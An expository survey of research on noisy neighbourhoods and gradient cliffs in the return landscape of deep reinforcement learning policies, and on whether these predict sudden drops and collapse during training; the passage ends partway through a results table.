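# Noise and cliffs in the return landscape as predictors of policy collapse in deep reinforcement learning

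## Returns, policy updates and the failures to be predicted

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state), takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. When the policy is a neural network, its parameters, written θ, are the network's weights, usually thousands of numbers or more. Training changes these weights so that the agent earns more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to a fall, a win or a time limit, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

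Policies often get worse during training. A simulated robot that ran well can start falling over after a handful of updates, and its return can drop by half or more. The next few updates sometimes repair the damage, but some runs never recover. Researchers have looked for the cause in the return landscape, the mapping from a policy's parameters θ to its return, which some papers call the reward surface. Around some policies, tiny changes in θ give widely different returns (a noisy neighbourhood), and in some directions the return falls sharply within a short distance (a cliff). Researchers can measure both features at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. The features could therefore serve as early warnings of collapse, but their presence doesn't guarantee that they predict it.

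Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of benchmark, locomotion tasks and Atari games. In the locomotion tasks, which include Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, the policy controls the joints of a simple body in a physics simulator such as MuJoCo or Brax and earns reward mostly for moving forward. Falling ends the episode in Walker2d, so a robot that falls 300 steps into a 1,000-step episode loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining 700. In the Atari games, the policy takes the screen as input, outputs joystick moves and earns points.

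### Expected return and the return of one rollout

The main studies of the landscape measure different quantities under similar names. Training algorithms aim to raise the expected return, J(θ). The start state usually varies from one episode to the next, and many policies choose their actions partly at random, so the same θ gives a different return each time. J(θ) is the average over all that randomness:

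J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at or just below 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped J(θ) for 27 tasks. They set γ to 1, so that every reward counted in full, and estimated each point from at least 200,000 simulation steps. The standard error still varied widely by task, averaging about 2% of the mean return on Walker2d but 65% on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. A dip on the map for Montezuma's Revenge could therefore easily be sampling error.

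Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured a narrower quantity, R(θ), the return of one rollout (a single run of the policy through an episode). They removed every source of chance by starting each episode in the same reference state and using a deterministic policy and simulator. The same θ therefore always gives the same return, so any variation in R(θ) among neighbouring policies must come from their parameters.

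Because R(θ) is measured from a single reference state, its landscape can look far more jagged than that of J(θ) for the same policies. Suppose an update leaves a robot running as before from nine start positions in ten but makes it fall at once from the tenth. J(θ) drops by about 10%, while R(θ) drops to almost nothing if the reference state is the tenth position and otherwise stays the same. Rahn and colleagues repeated their measurements from other states, for three training runs on Ant and Walker2d, and still found large drops, so the drops are not peculiar to one reference state. But each of those measurements is also a single rollout, and averaging over start states could remove much of the scatter.

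The measured returns also differ from what the algorithms optimise. Rahn and colleagues trained all their policies with γ = 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps ahead counts for just over a third of an immediate one, and then scored them on undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. A policy's measured return could therefore fall while it improved on the training objective, even when nothing went wrong in the update.

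### What one update does

A policy gradient method estimates which small change in θ would raise J(θ) fastest, and then makes that change. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each action, estimate how much better or worse it was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. This difference is the advantage.
3. Find the change in θ that would make each action more likely, and weight it by the advantage, so that good actions become more likely and bad ones less.
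4. Average these changes over the batch, multiply by a small number (the learning rate) and add the result to θ.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the estimated gradient as

ĝ = average over t of [∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ]

where πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space from step 3, and Âₜ is the estimated advantage. The new parameters are θ + ηĝ, with η the learning rate.

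The advantage is usually estimated with a second neural network, the critic, which learns to predict the return that will follow from each state (the policy is then called the actor). Suppose the critic predicts a return of 50 from the current state. The agent acts, receives a reward of 2 and lands in a state from which the critic predicts 52. With γ = 0.99, the estimated advantage is 2 + 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 3.48, and the update makes that action more likely. As the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, subtracting the 50 makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. Using the 52 in place of the rewards that actually follow reduces the noise further, but errors in the critic's predictions then affect the update.

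An update can hurt a policy because the batch was unrepresentative or because the critic was wrong. Even an update in the right direction can hurt if the step is too long, because the gradient is accurate only near θ. These three cases look the same on a training curve.

### How A2C, PPO, TD3 and SAC differ

Four algorithms recur in the landscape studies, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies all four as actor-critic methods. They differ in where they get the data for an update and how they keep the update small.

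A2C (advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the environment in parallel, collects a short stretch of fresh experience from each, makes one update and discards the data. It has no rule to stop the new policy from behaving very differently from the old one. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that A2C lacks this safeguard and that performance can drop sharply as a result.

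PPO (proximal policy optimization) also collects fresh data, but makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that PPO can reuse a batch because it corrects for the change in the policy, using the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that gathered the data. PPO also clips that ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had probability 0.30, the objective stops improving once its probability passes 0.36. Clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability further, but changes aimed at other states can still push it past the limit.

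Clipping greatly improved PPO's performance when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at its usual setting and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty, mainly because the unclipped version did very badly on HalfCheetah. However, the clip restrains changes in action probabilities and does not directly limit changes in return. If a robot is close to losing its balance, a slight change in its actions may be enough to make it fall.

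TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) stores past experience in a replay buffer and draws a small random sample, a minibatch, for each update. Its policy maps each state to one action, with noise added during training for exploration. Its critic scores state-action pairs, and each policy update shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's score. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 to address a weakness of this kind of update. If the critic overrates a bad action, the policy moves towards it, and the policy's new behaviour can then reinforce the error. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the learning target. It also updates the policy less often than the critics, so that their estimates have time to settle. These measures make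 the estimates behind each policy update more reliable, but they don't limit how much an update can change the policy's behaviour.

SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from a replay buffer, uses two critics and has no counterpart to PPO's clip. Its policy is stochastic, and its objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's action choices are. According to *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this bonus encourages exploration and makes training more stable.

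These differences make it hard to compare "a single update" between algorithms. In the experiments of Rahn and colleagues, each TD3 or SAC update used 256 stored transitions (single steps of experience), while a PPO batch contained 32,768 newly collected ones, from 2,048 parallel simulations of 16 steps each. PPO's learning rate was also almost nine times as high. Repeating a TD3 update with another minibatch and repeating a PPO update with another batch both fairly test what training might do next, but the two perturbations differ in size.

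### Four outcomes and how to score them

Four outcomes need separate forecasts, though writing on instability often conflates them. The first is a sharp drop in return after a single update to a checkpoint. The second is repeated instability, in which the return keeps dropping and recovering over a stretch of training. The third is lasting collapse, or policy collapse, a large fall from which the run does not recover within the period studied. The fourth is the quality of the final policy, which is how well the agent performs once training stops, regardless of any earlier drops.

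A standard set of scores comes from Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They borrowed two measures from finance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst given fraction of outcomes:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X) is the value that cuts off the lowest fraction α of X. With 100 returns and α = 0.1, it is the average of the worst ten. Drawdown is the current return minus the highest return so far in the run, so it is zero at a new peak and negative otherwise.

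Chan and colleagues measured short-term risk as the CVaR of changes from one evaluation to the next, and long-term risk as the CVaR of drawdowns, which captures even a slow decline made of many small losses. They also applied CVaR to the final returns of many runs to measure how badly the worst runs turn out. Three invented runs, each evaluated six times, show how these scores can disagree.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
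|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 1000, 2000, 3000, 1200, 2900, 3000 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 2500, 2000, 1500 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 200, 200, 200 |
| Worst change between evaluations | −1800 | −500 | −2800 |
| Worst drawdown | −1800 | −1500 | −2800 |
| CVaR of drawdown, worst half | −633 | −1000 | −2800 |
| Final return | 3000 | 1500 | 200 |

Run A looks worse than run B when they are compared by worst drawdown, although A recovers fully and B ends at half its peak. Averaging over the worst half of the drawdowns makes B look worse instead. Whether B counts as a collapse depends on how large a loss the definition requires and on what B's returns would have been from the seventh evaluation onward. A drawdown score specifies neither a minimum loss nor how long to wait for recovery, so a study of collapse has to fix both in advance.

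Measured drawdown also depends on how often the policy is evaluated. Without the fourth evaluation, run A's worst drawdown would fall from 1,800 to 100. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing long-term risk between experiments that evaluate at different intervals.

Their results give good reason to treat the outcomes separately. On simulated locomotion tasks, with 30 runs per algorithm on each task, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. Both were relatively unreliable once training had ended and the policy was held fixed. This comparison is between algorithms, so it does not show whether safe checkpoints can be told from dangerous ones within the same algorithm. Their scores also describe what a run has already done. They evaluated the locomotion policies every 1,000 training steps, an interval that can contain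 hundreds of updates, so even their short-term score is little help in predicting the effect of the next update.

The last outcome depends on which checkpoint counts as final. Chan and colleagues used the last checkpoint from each run, so a late collapse would count in full. Sullivan and colleagues used the best checkpoint for their maps of trained policies, so a run could collapse and still be represented by an excellent policy. The best checkpoint usually came from the last tenth of training.

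### What a forecast has to add

A local measurement has to predict later drops better than the policy's current return, which is very easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues note that variability tends to grow with performance, and they rescale their scores for that reason. A policy that earns 5,000 has further to fall than one that earns 200, so a measure of local scatter might correlate with later drops simply because it rises with the return. However, Rahn and colleagues found policies with similar average returns after an update but very different spreads, so the spread may carry information that the average return does not.

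The extra information would have to be useful enough to justify the computation it requires. A post-update return distribution is the spread of returns over many alternative single updates to a policy. To estimate one, Rahn and colleagues made 1,000 such updates to a checkpoint and ran each resulting policy for up to 1,000 steps. That is up to a million simulation steps per checkpoint, as many as in an entire TD3 or SAC training run in their experiments.

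The four outcomes also differ in how hard they are to predict. A procedure that samples a thousand possible next updates should be good at forecasting a drop after the next update, because it comes close to observing that drop directly. Instability over the following hundred thousand updates, lasting collapse and final quality are much harder to forecast, because by then the policy will have moved away from where the samples were taken.

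An experiment could settle whether the local measurement improves forecasts made from the current return alone. It would use checkpoints from runs that played no part in designing the measurement, and would specify one outcome and the stretch of later training in which it may occur. It would then forecast that outcome with and without the local measurement, using the current return both times, and compare the accuracy of the two forecasts.

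## The case that nearby policies reveal a policy's risk of failure

Each training update changes a policy's parameters θ, so the return measured at one θ belongs to a policy that the next update will replace. Rahn and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) argue that the returns of policies one small step away are a better guide to how good θ is. Two policies can earn the same return now, yet one may keep it after almost any update while the other would lose most of it after one in twenty possible updates. If so, checkpoints differ in a risk that the training curve does not show.

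Rahn and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that SAC found for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which earned about the same return. When the researchers applied 10,000 alternative updates to each policy, one policy's returns stayed close to their average, while the other's had a thick tail of low returns. At least for this pair, the difference in spread went along with a visible difference in behaviour. The steadier policy hopped upright, sometimes rather slowly, while the riskier one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to end in a fall.

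### Measuring the returns after one update

The procedure for a single checkpoint runs as follows:

1. Load the checkpoint's parameters, θ.
2. Draw a random batch of data and make one update with the algorithm that trained the policy.
3. Run the updated policy for 1,000 steps from the reference state, with exploration noise switched off, and record the return.
4. Go back to the original θ and repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new batch, until there are 1,000 returns.
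5. Compute the mean, standard deviation, skewness and left-tail probability of those returns.

Because of step 4, each of the 1,000 updates starts from the same policy, so they don't accumulate. TD3 and SAC draw the batches from their replay buffers, while for PPO a randomly perturbed copy of the policy collects fresh data for each update. The post-update return is R(u(θ, X)), where u is the algorithm's update rule and X is the random batch, which is the only remaining source of randomness.

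This spread differs from the variation that a single fixed policy shows in a noisy environment. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) studied that variation in *Beyond Expected Return* by running the same policy many times, and they called a policy's ability to obtain similar returns each time its reproducibility. They also point out that infinitely many return distributions have the same mean, which applies equally to post-update returns. But a perfectly reproducible policy could still collapse after a single update, so neither measurement can replace the other.

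The standard deviation shows how widely the post-update returns vary, but it counts unusually good results in the same way as unusually bad ones. Skewness measures asymmetry, and is negative when the rare results lie far below the rest. Its size is hard to interpret, though: a skewness of −4 does not translate into a number of failures. Rahn and colleagues therefore introduced the left-tail probability (LTP):

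LTP_α(Y) = P[0 ≤ Y < α × mode(Y)]

Here Y is the post-update return, and the mode is its most common value. They set α to 1/2, so the LTP is the share of updates that leave the policy with less than half of its most common return. To estimate the mode, they sort the 1,000 returns into a 100-bin histogram and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. The mode is a better reference point than the mean because failures pull the mean down, and the mean may not be close to any return the policy usually gets. Dividing by the mode also allows comparisons between policies with very different returns. The formula assumes positive returns, so the LTP is not properly defined for the few policies with negative returns.

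### Two policies with the same average

Two invented policies show how the statistics differ. Policy A returns 3,000 after every update. Policy B returns 3,150 after 95% of updates and 150 after the other 5%. Both average 3,000, since 0.95 × 3,150 + 0.05 × 150 = 3,000.

B's histogram runs from 150 to 3,150, so each of its 100 bins is 30 wide. The fullest bin is the top one, with a midpoint of 3,135. Only the returns of 150 lie below half of that, about 1,568, so B's LTP is 5%. Its 10% CVaR (the mean of the worst tenth of the returns) is 1,650, because half of the returns in the worst tenth are 150 and half are 3,150.

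Policy C, in the last column, works like B but fails after 60% of updates.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-update returns | always 3,000 | 3,150 (95%) or 150 (5%) | 3,150 (40%) or 150 (60%) |
| Mean | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 654 | 1,470 |
| Skewness | undefined | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| LTP | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% CVaR | 3,000 | 1,650 | 150 |

C is by far the most dangerous of the three, but its LTP is zero. Failure has become its most common result, so the LTP now measures drops from 150. Similarly, Rahn and colleagues point out that a policy that always does badly has a very low LTP, because its return can't fall much further, so they used CVaR instead of LTP to decide which updates to reject in their later experiments. When they ranked policies by 1% CVaR, only those with both high returns and low LTPs were near the top. A ranking by mean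 return depended little on LTP. An LTP is therefore of limited use for judging safety without the mean return.

A 5% risk per update adds up because training makes many updates. If B's risk stayed at 5% and each update were an independent draw, the chance of at least one such drop within 20 updates would be 64%. In these experiments TD3 updated its policy at every second simulation step, or about 500,000 times per run. A run that spent 1,000 of those updates at an LTP of 5% would have about 50 drops. TD3 still learns good policies on these tasks, so most of these drops probably reverse quickly. The calculation is rough because each update moves the policy to a new point with its own LTP.

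### The survey of 600 policies per task

To find out how common policies like B are, Rahn and colleagues trained TD3, SAC and PPO on each of four Brax tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They used 20 random seeds per algorithm and saved 10 evenly spaced checkpoints from each run, which gave 600 policies per task. Evaluating 1,000 updates to each policy required 600,000 rollouts per task.

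Policies with similar mean returns had very different spreads. On Ant, standard deviations ranged from close to zero to well over 1,000. The distributions often had long lower tails, and many of the policies with such tails had unexpectedly poor returns after up to roughly 10% of updates. B's 5% is therefore within the range seen in real training.

All three algorithms produced policies with such tails. The risk also varied between checkpoints from the same algorithm, which Chan and colleagues could not detect because they compared algorithms.

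However, the survey describes what one update would do to each of the 600 policies. It does not follow the runs forward to see whether those with higher LTPs later had more trouble. The policies also came from 60 runs per task, and checkpoints from the same run are related, so there are well under 600 independent examples.

### One misstep causes most of the loss

When an update halves a robot's return, the robot might be moving worse throughout the episode, or it might be moving as well as before until something goes wrong. Rahn and colleagues compared individual rollouts to find out which happens.

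For each task, they randomly chose 10 TD3 policies with an LTP above zero. From the updates to each policy, they picked one successful rollout, with a return within 10% of the post-update mean, and one failing rollout, with a return below half the mode. They then plotted the two running totals of reward against each other. The curve follows the diagonal while both robots earn reward at the same rate, and turns horizontal if the failing robot stops earning reward.

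Nearly all the curves began on the diagonal, and many then turned sharply to horizontal. In Walker2d, the two robots walked with almost the same gait until just before one of them fell, which ended its episode. Falling doesn't end an episode in HalfCheetah, so the failing robot got stuck in a position where it earned little reward. Sometimes it freed itself and went back to earning reward at the same rate as the successful one. The Hopper and Ant rollouts followed the same pattern, though some failing robots collected negative reward after the misstep.

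The current return can be a poor guide to risk, partly because a policy can act well in nearly every state it visits and still depend on getting one difficult stride right. Its return stays high until an update changes the action taken at that moment. The loss then depends mainly on when the robot missteps and whether it can recover, so a very small change in the policy can eliminate most of the return.

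The comparison covers only large failures, because it required the failing return to be below half the mode. An update that slowed the robot by 20% for the whole episode would not have counted, so gradual losses of that size could also be common. The paired rollouts also don't show why the update changed the crucial action. One possible reason is churn, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the batch. Training on a batch of ordinary walking could change what the robot does when it is about to trip. Another possibility is that the actions differ slightly from the start and chaotic dynamics amplify the difference.

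### Other start states, scales and tasks

To check other start states, Rahn and colleagues used states that the TD3 runs had stored during training, and averaged the LTP over each run's checkpoints. The long tails remained. Results varied somewhat between runs, but failures showed no particular pattern with when in training the state was recorded, even though the robot presumably moved better later in training.

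They also examined whether the roughness depends on the size of the step. They computed two alternative updates to a Hopper policy and evaluated the return on a grid with these updates as its axes, each running from three updates backwards to three updates forwards. They then zoomed in twice, keeping the same number of grid points, and the jagged pattern looked much the same at every scale. If this holds generally, a lower learning rate would shorten the steps without making the landscape they cross any smoother. But the evidence is a visual comparison around one example, and it doesn't show how often an update a tenth of the usual size would cause a failure.

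Rahn and colleagues also tested TD3 and SAC on another set of simulated robots, the DeepMind Control Suite, using two tasks with a four-legged robot and three with a humanoid. They again found that policies with similar mean returns differed in how widely their returns spread. On the humanoid tasks, some distributions were skewed the other way, with rare returns that were unusually high. Such returns increase the standard deviation, which makes the policy look unstable, but the LTP measures only unusually low returns.

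Atari is a harder test of the method because the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves and has no gait that an update could disrupt. Rahn and colleagues trained PPO on Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout and Seaquest, with five runs of 10 million steps per game, and made 1,000 alternative updates to each of 10 checkpoints per run. Single updates still changed the score a great deal, and in most cases the standard deviation was large compared with the mean.

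However, the Atari distributions had varied shapes, and LTP described them less well. LTP works best when a policy has one typical result and a few failures far below it, such as a robot that usually completes its run but sometimes falls. If scores are spread over several peaks, the fullest of the 100 bins may hold only slightly more returns than the next fullest. A small change in the sample could then move the mode to a different peak and change the LTP, even if the risk stayed the same. The evidence that one update can greatly change the return is therefore broader than the evidence that LTP measures this well.

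### Whether a copied policy inherits the risk

A high LTP might be a property of a policy's behaviour or of its parameters. A gait that nearly topples the robot at every stride would be risky whichever network produced it, but two networks can also produce the same movements and respond differently to an update. Rahn and colleagues ran a relevant experiment using behaviour cloning, which trains a new network to imitate an existing policy.

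For each of the four Brax tasks, they took five policies from each of 10 TD3 runs as teachers. They labelled every state that a teacher's run had stored by the time the teacher was taken with the action the teacher would choose there. They then trained a new network for a million gradient steps to reproduce those actions and saved 10 clones along the way, which makes 500 pairs of teacher and clone per task. To measure a clone's post-update returns, they applied 1,000 alternative single cloning steps to it instead of TD3 updates.

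The table gives the correlations between teachers and clones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Task | Correlation of mean post-update return | Correlation of LTP |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| Ant | 0.994 | 0.763 |
| Hopper | 0.753 | 0.449 |
| Walker2d | 0.973 | 0.218 |

On HalfCheetah, clones of risky teachers were nearly always risky too. A linear fit to the teachers' LTPs would account for about 95% of the variance in the clones' LTPs. On Walker2d, such a fit would account for only about 5%, although the clones' mean returns tracked their teachers' almost as closely as on HalfCheetah. Cloning a Walker2d policy well enough to match its mean return therefore does not reproduce its risk of failure.

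The experiment can't establish that LTP depends on behaviour in HalfCheetah and on parameters in Walker2d, because the clones differed from their teachers in more than their weights. The clones' updates came from a different objective, so the perturbations could differ in size and direction. A clone could also match its teacher in ordinary strides but differ in the rare moments before a fall, where the failure analysis suggests that most of the damage happens. Such a clone would have nearly the same mean return but slightly different behaviour. On Hopper, even the mean returns of clones and teachers were less closely related, so poor imitation may explain part of the low LTP correlation there.

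The correlations also need some caution, because the 500 pairs on each task come from only 50 teachers and a few policies with very high LTPs can dominate a correlation when most values are small. A cleaner test would first confirm that teacher and clone behave alike when close to falling, then perturb both so that their actions change by the same amount.

Even so, the Walker2d result counts against treating LTP as a fixed trait of a gait. This matters for prediction because a policy's parameters keep changing after its gait has settled. If the risk of failure depends on those parameters, a checkpoint's LTP may go out of date while the robot still moves the same way.

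Cloning also gives some evidence about the cause of the roughness. A clone learns from fixed, correct examples, without a critic or changing targets. Yet averaged over the four tasks, the clones had LTPs similar to those of the TD3 policies. A policy can therefore be fragile without critic errors, though such errors may still make an update worse or lead training towards risky gaits.

### Later measurements by other groups

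*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2023 measurements. It trained PPO on the same four Brax tasks, with 10 seeds and 60 million steps per run. The standard deviation of the post-update returns averaged 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. So a separate group using its own implementation also found that single updates can scatter the return widely. However, the paper did not report LTPs, and a standard deviation can't show whether the 799 on Walker2d comes from a few falls or from moderate variation after every update. The evidence for tails of up to roughly 10% still comes only from the 2023 measurements.

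Jabs and colleagues also proposed that the scatter may come from errors in the critic. If updates change the real returns a lot but barely change the critic's predictions, the advantages estimated from those predictions may push the next update in the wrong direction. Over 10,000 updates per task, the correlation between the critic's values and the returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Hopper and Ant, and 0.20 on Walker2d.

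Walker2d fits the proposal, with the weakest correlation and the widest spread. But HalfCheetah had the strongest correlation and a wider spread than either Ant or Hopper. Raw spreads are hard to compare between tasks with different levels of return, and four tasks are too few to settle the matter. Jabs and colleagues rely more on comparing algorithms within each task. HalfCheetah was the only task where none of their alternative algorithms had a narrower spread than ordinary PPO. The cloning experiment suggests that the critic can be only part of the explanation, since clones without a critic were about as fragile.

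Other researchers have perturbed the parameters with random noise instead of updates. An early example is *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), a study of evolution strategies (ES), which train a network by testing randomly altered copies and moving towards those that do well. Its robustness score is the median return of the altered copies divided by the return of the original. ES policies scored higher than those from TRPO, a gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy, and TRPO policies scored higher than those from a genetic algorithm. Because it uses the median, this score misses rare failures. If policy B earned 3,150 before any change and the noise affected its return in the same way as its updates do, it would get a perfect score of 1, despite losing nearly all its return 5% of the time.

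In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents whose task changes during training. They add random noise to each layer of the network, in proportion to the size of that layer's weights, and define the width of the neighbourhood as the noise level at which half of the altered policies no longer solve the task. To measure how much the neighbourhoods of two successive tasks overlap, they set the noise at 10% of each layer's weight norm and count the altered policies that solve both tasks.

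ES had the widest neighbourhoods, and methods with more overlap better balanced learning new tasks with remembering old ones. This links a local measurement to behaviour later in training, which the 2023 survey did not attempt. But the comparison is between training methods, and ES trains under random perturbations from the start, which could produce both the wide neighbourhoods and the good balance. We therefore can't infer whether PPO checkpoints with wider neighbourhoods would cope better than other PPO checkpoints. The width also marks the point where half of the altered policies fail, so it need not agree with an LTP, which counts the rare failures one update away.

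A trained robot can also meet disturbances that don't change its policy's parameters, such as a push or a faulty sensor reading. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the abrupt changes in return that Rahn and colleagues found, and studies how disturbances of the state affect the total reward of fully trained policies. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a low LTP may also cope better with unexpected disturbances during use, but they did not test this, since their experiments changed only the parameters and the start state.

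## The case that cliffs along the gradient cause sudden drops

A post-update return distribution shows the returns that alternative updates reach, but not the returns at parameters between the old and new ones. Along the way, the return might fall steadily, or it might rise for a while and then drop sharply. Many researchers suspect the sharp drop. They think the gradient does point towards better policies, but only for a short distance, so an update that goes slightly too far produces a much worse policy than the one it started from. In 2018, a widely read blog article explained PPO's clipping as protection against stepping off a cliff.

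Cliffs can explain sudden drops only if they exist along the gradient, real updates head towards them, and the steps are long enough to reach them.

### What an update's path looks like

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) drew the first maps of this kind in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, to check whether PPO and TRPO behave as their theory predicts. Both algorithms improve a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the return that they can compute from the latest batch of data. The maps show the surrogate and the true return over a plane whose axes are the algorithm's step and a random direction. The two landscapes did not match, and later in training some PPO steps lowered the true return. A policy can therefore get worse without any cliff, when the step leads downhill from the start.

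Sullivan and colleagues also found that the algorithms estimate the gradient only roughly. Estimates from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical batch, correlated poorly with the "true" gradient, which the researchers approximated from a far larger sample. They interpret their plots as evidence that following such estimates rarely leads to better policies than moving in a random direction.

The map of the true return was jagged with few samples per point and smooth with many. A cliff on a map is therefore weak evidence of a real drop in return unless each point is estimated from many samples.

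### Maps along random directions

Sullivan and colleagues mapped twelve Atari games, ten MuJoCo tasks and five classic control tasks, which are small textbook problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained PPO on each task with settings that other researchers had tuned.

To map a trained policy, they picked two random directions in parameter space, moved θ by various amounts along each, and plotted the average return as height. The directions need careful scaling because policies that behave identically could otherwise appear to differ in sharpness. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but it changes the effect of a fixed-size perturbation.

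Filter normalisation, a technique from research on image classifiers, deals with this by matching the perturbation to the weights:

d_{i,j} ← (d_{i,j} / ‖d_{i,j}‖) × ‖θ_{i,j}‖

Here θ_{i,j} is the group of weights that feeds unit j in layer i (a filter), d_{i,j} is the matching part of the random direction, and ‖·‖ is length, the square root of the sum of squares. If the weights into one unit have length 2, the formula rescales that unit's random numbers to length 2 as well. Most of the maps had 31 × 31 points. At 200,000 simulation steps per point, each of these maps took about 192 million steps.

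Easy tasks had broad peaks or plateaus, which in classic control often filled the whole map. In Atari games with rare rewards, the maps were mostly flat or covered in noisy spikes. The maps also depended more on the task than on the particular run. When the researchers trained 18 new agents on each of four tasks, the maps for each task looked very similar.

However, these maps show little of the region that training will move through, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

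### Searching along the gradient

Sullivan and colleagues therefore made a second set of plots along the gradient itself, using checkpoints spaced evenly through training. They estimated each gradient from 1,000,000 environment steps, about 500 times the batch that Ilyas and colleagues had found inadequate, and divided it by its length to make distances comparable across checkpoints. They measured the return at 20 points up to a distance of 0.4, with 10 extra points near the start.

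Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every task. The return often changed much faster along the gradient than along a random direction, and on some checkpoints it rose briefly and then fell sharply. The most extreme cliffs were in easy tasks such as CartPole and InvertedDoublePendulum, where the agent balances one pole or two jointed poles on a cart. The harder Atari games mostly had flat, noisy lines, so a steep cliff does not indicate that PPO will struggle with a task.

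The researchers classed a checkpoint as a cliff if the return along the gradient met two conditions:

- It fell by at least 50% within a normalised distance of 0.04.
- The fall was at least 25% of the full range of returns across all checkpoints in that task's plot.

The short distance limits the cliffs to those an update could plausibly reach, and the minimum size reduces the risk of mistaking evaluation noise for a cliff. If the returns in a plot range from 0 to 4,000, a fall must be at least 1,000 to count. A drop from 2,000 to 900 therefore counts, but a drop from 600 to 0 doesn't, even though it is a loss of the entire return. As a result, cliff checkpoints will tend to have high returns for their task.

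Ordinary training can move a network's parameters a distance of 0.04. In a network with 5,000 parameters, an update that changes each parameter by 0.0003 has a length of 0.0003 × √5,000, or about 0.02, so two such updates in the same direction would be enough. But the criterion uses the same 0.04 for networks of every size, and in the much larger networks that play Atari from the screen, that distance is a far smaller change per parameter.

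### Why the gradient might lead to cliffs

Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces*, offer an explanation for why cliffs appear along the gradient but not, as a rule, along random directions. They studied PPO and SAC on 12 tasks and measured the curvature of each algorithm's training loss, which is how quickly the slope changes along a given direction. In PPO's loss, a few directions had large curvature and the rest had almost none. The researchers then calculated how much of the gradient g lies within the 100 most curved directions:

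S = ‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖²

P projects the gradient onto those 100 directions, so S is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within them and 0 if it lies entirely outside. For PPO, 100 directions are about 2% of the total, so a random direction would score about 0.02 on average. The gradient scored much higher, and so did gradients from small training batches.

High curvature brings the best point along the gradient closer. If the slope at the checkpoint is s and the return bends downwards with curvature κ, then the return at a distance x is roughly

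J(θ) + sx − ½κx²

This peaks at x = s/κ and falls back to its starting value at x = 2s/κ. Doubling the curvature halves both distances, so the same update is more likely to overshoot.

Yet curvature at the checkpoint can't explain all the cliffs. In the formula, moving a given distance against the gradient always gives a lower return than moving the same distance along it. Sullivan and colleagues saw the opposite on InvertedDoublePendulum, where the return dropped much faster along the gradient than against it. That drop depends on something further along the path, such as a point where the policy can no longer keep the poles up.

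The explanation also depends on a close link between the loss and the return, because Schneider and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss. They describe this link as a basic assumption of policy gradient methods. But Ilyas and colleagues found that PPO's surrogate objective and the true return had different landscapes, so high curvature in one need not mean high curvature in the other.

### Whether A2C and PPO fall off

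To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues selected 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 non-cliff ones. From each checkpoint they trained with A2C or PPO for 2,048 environment steps, enough for a few gradient steps, and measured the average return over 1,000 episodes before and after. They ran 10 trials per checkpoint. They also varied the learning rate and the rollout length (how many steps each parallel environment contributes to an update) to ensure that some updates would go far enough to reach the cliff.

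The table gives the average change in return.

| Rollout length | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, non-cliff | PPO, cliff | PPO, non-cliff |
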